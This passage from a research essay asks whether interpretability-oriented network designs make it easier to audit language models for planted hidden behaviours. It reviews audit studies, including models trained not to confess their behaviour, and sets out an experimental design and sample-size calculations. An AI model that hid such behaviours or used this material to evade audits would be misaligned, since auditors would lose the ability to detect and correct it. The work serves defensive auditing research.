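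AI agents read the original conversation and predicted whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, even after a night of automated attempts to find better prompts and settings.

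Karvonen and colleagues also looked at why, and found that the tools' descriptions nearly always included both the thing being edited and the resulting behaviour but hardly ever connected them. For the tool that describes activations in ordinary language, an explicit statement of cause appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Premise 4 failed in practice here, because the agents had readable descriptions of the parts and still had to guess how they fitted together. The agents could not run interventions, because that would have given away the answer, so the result doesn't cover auditors who use readable units to choose their experiments.

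Better descriptions don't guarantee better audits. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked these autoencoders during training. Every measure improved early on, but longer training could make them worse at some auditing tasks.

It is unclear how far these results apply to people. Anthropic notes that its agents share some of human auditors' weaknesses but also fail in ways a person wouldn't, such as losing track during a long investigation, and that this limits what we can learn from the results about which tools would help people. A person might have seen the programming feature and immediately thought of cheating. All of these studies also compare tools on ordinary networks, and none compares a network designed for legibility with one that isn't.

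### The missing experiment

A direct test of premise 5 would start by training two designs, such as a standard transformer and a SoLU transformer, on the same data to the same level of performance. SoLU is a practical first choice because it takes almost no extra compute to train, unlike a weight-sparse transformer.

Researchers would then plant the same behaviours in both designs. Each behaviour has to appear about equally often in both, or auditors will find it more easily in the design that shows it more. Szablewski and colleagues did this by adjusting the training, which kept most of their models within 6 percentage points of a reference model with the same behaviour. Some models should have no planted behaviour, so that auditors who always report a problem get some answers wrong.

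The method of planting a behaviour also affects how fair the test is. Sheshadri and colleagues used adapters, which are small sets of added weights. In a weight-sparse transformer, an ordinary adapter would fill in connections that the design is meant to leave out, and the planted behaviour would sit in the only part of the network that isn't sparse. Including the behaviour in the original training data would be fairer.

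Next, the researchers would assign auditors at random to one of four groups:

| | Standard design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | Chat and outputs | Chat and outputs |
| Behaviour and internals | The same, plus tools for reading units | The same, plus tools for reading units |

The behaviour-only groups are needed because a behaviour might be easier to find through conversation in one design than in the other. If auditors without access to the internals also do better on the new design, legible units are not the reason. The groups with access should get the best available tools for each design, including dictionary features and AI assistants, because a developer who keeps the standard design would have those too.

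Every auditor would have the same time limit and training, and would know that a behaviour may be present but not what it is. At the end, they would describe the behaviour in a sentence or two and say what triggers it. Graders who don't know which design the auditor had would compare the description with the planted behaviour. Allowing ten guesses, as *AuditBench* does, would be too generous for a test of whether the auditor knows the answer.

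To compare speed, researchers should measure the share of auditors in each group who have the right answer after each hour, rather than the average time to success, which can rise even when no auditor is worse off. Suppose that 40 of 100 auditors solve the standard network, each in two hours. On the new network, the same 40 take two hours and another 20 succeed after six. The average time to success rises from 2 hours to 3.3.

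Separate raters would judge a random sample of units from every network, without knowing the network's design or what the auditors found. If the auditors rated the units themselves, their success or failure in the audit could bias their ratings. The researchers should also register their hypotheses and analysis in advance, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues did.

### How many auditors it would take

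Suppose that 40% of auditors succeed with the standard design, not far from the 35.5% of the agents in *AuditBench* who had only chat, and that the new design raises this to 60%. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two rates and *p̄* their average. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

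With these rates, the numerator is (1.386 + 0.583)², or 3.88, and the denominator is 0.04, which gives 97 auditors per group. Detecting a difference of 10 points instead of 20 would require roughly four times as many.

That is enough to compare the two groups who can see the internals. Premise 5 is a stronger claim, that the new design adds more to what auditors can learn from behaviour alone. To test it, the researchers would calculate how much auditors gain from seeing the internals of each design, then compare the two gains. If the other three groups all succeed 40% of the time, this comparison requires about 189 auditors in each of the four groups, or 756 in total.

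Having each auditor examine several models, with a different planted behaviour in each, would reduce the number. The saving is limited because a skilled auditor tends to do well on all of them. If an auditor examines *m* models and the correlation between any two of the results is *r*, the number of auditors falls by a factor of

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

With four models and a correlation of 0.3, this is about 2.1. The simple comparison then needs 47 auditors per group instead of 97, and the full one needs 90 instead of 189. At four hours per model, the full experiment would take 5,760 hours of skilled work.

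The cost helps explain why nobody has run this experiment. Researchers could reasonably run it with AI agents first, to discard designs that make no difference and to estimate the success rates. Sheshadri and colleagues already run 896 investigations for each set of tools. Results from agents would not necessarily hold for people, but they would still be useful because developers increasingly rely on agents for audits.

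### Why one network of each design is not enough

If an experiment compares one standard network with one new network, even hundreds of auditors can establish only which of those two networks is easier to audit, not which design is better. The result could depend on chance differences in their training.

Training can greatly affect how often audits succeed. In *AuditBench*, all 56 models came from the same base model, yet success averaged 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned it from examples and were then trained more strongly not to confess to it.

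Szablewski and colleagues checked whether such differences arise only because some models show the behaviour more strongly. They trained 61 small models with seven methods and three harmless planted behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, and matched the strength of each behaviour. The behaviour was still much easier for AI investigators and automated measures to detect from some models' internals than from others. It was often hardest to detect when the researchers had worked it into the model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards. The method that worked best for one behaviour or base model was often not the best for another.

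The two base models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it, have different architectures, and the results differed between them. None of the recent work comes closer to comparing how easy different architectures are to audit. But the models also differ in training data and much else, and each architecture was represented by only one base model.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that audit results tend to differ when the planted behaviours are more realistic by several measures. This is only a correlation, but it is another reason to plant behaviours in more than one way.

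The effect on sample size is easy to calculate. Suppose that the success rate varies between networks of the same design with a standard deviation of *τ*, that the researchers train *k* networks of each design, and that *n* auditors examine networks of each design, one each. The standard error of the difference between the designs is roughly

SE = √[ 2*τ*²/*k* + (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*n* ]

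Adding auditors shrinks only the second term. An experiment has at least an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference only if the standard error is no more than about 7.1 points.

| Networks per design | Auditors per design if *τ* is 5 points | Auditors per design if *τ* is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5,000 | No number is enough |
| 2 | 185 | No number is enough |
| 4 | 125 | about 5,000 |
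| 8 | 108 | 185 |
| 16 | 101 | 125 |

These figures are slightly optimistic when there are few networks, because the researchers would also have to estimate *τ* from those networks. Nobody has measured *τ* for human auditors. Even if *τ* were 5 points, the experiment would be infeasible with one network of each design, but with eight it would need close to the original 97 auditors.

Each network should be trained separately from the start. Planting a behaviour eight times in copies of one finished network would average out chance variation in the planting, but not in the original training. Separate training is feasible for small models, although the planted behaviours would have to be simple enough for them to learn.

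Several networks per design would also let the researchers test whether people audit the better-rated networks more successfully. With 16 networks in total, each with its own unit ratings and audit results, the correlation between ratings and audit success would have to be about 0.5 to be statistically significant. It should also appear among networks of the same design, because otherwise the new design could have improved both the ratings and the audits for unrelated reasons.
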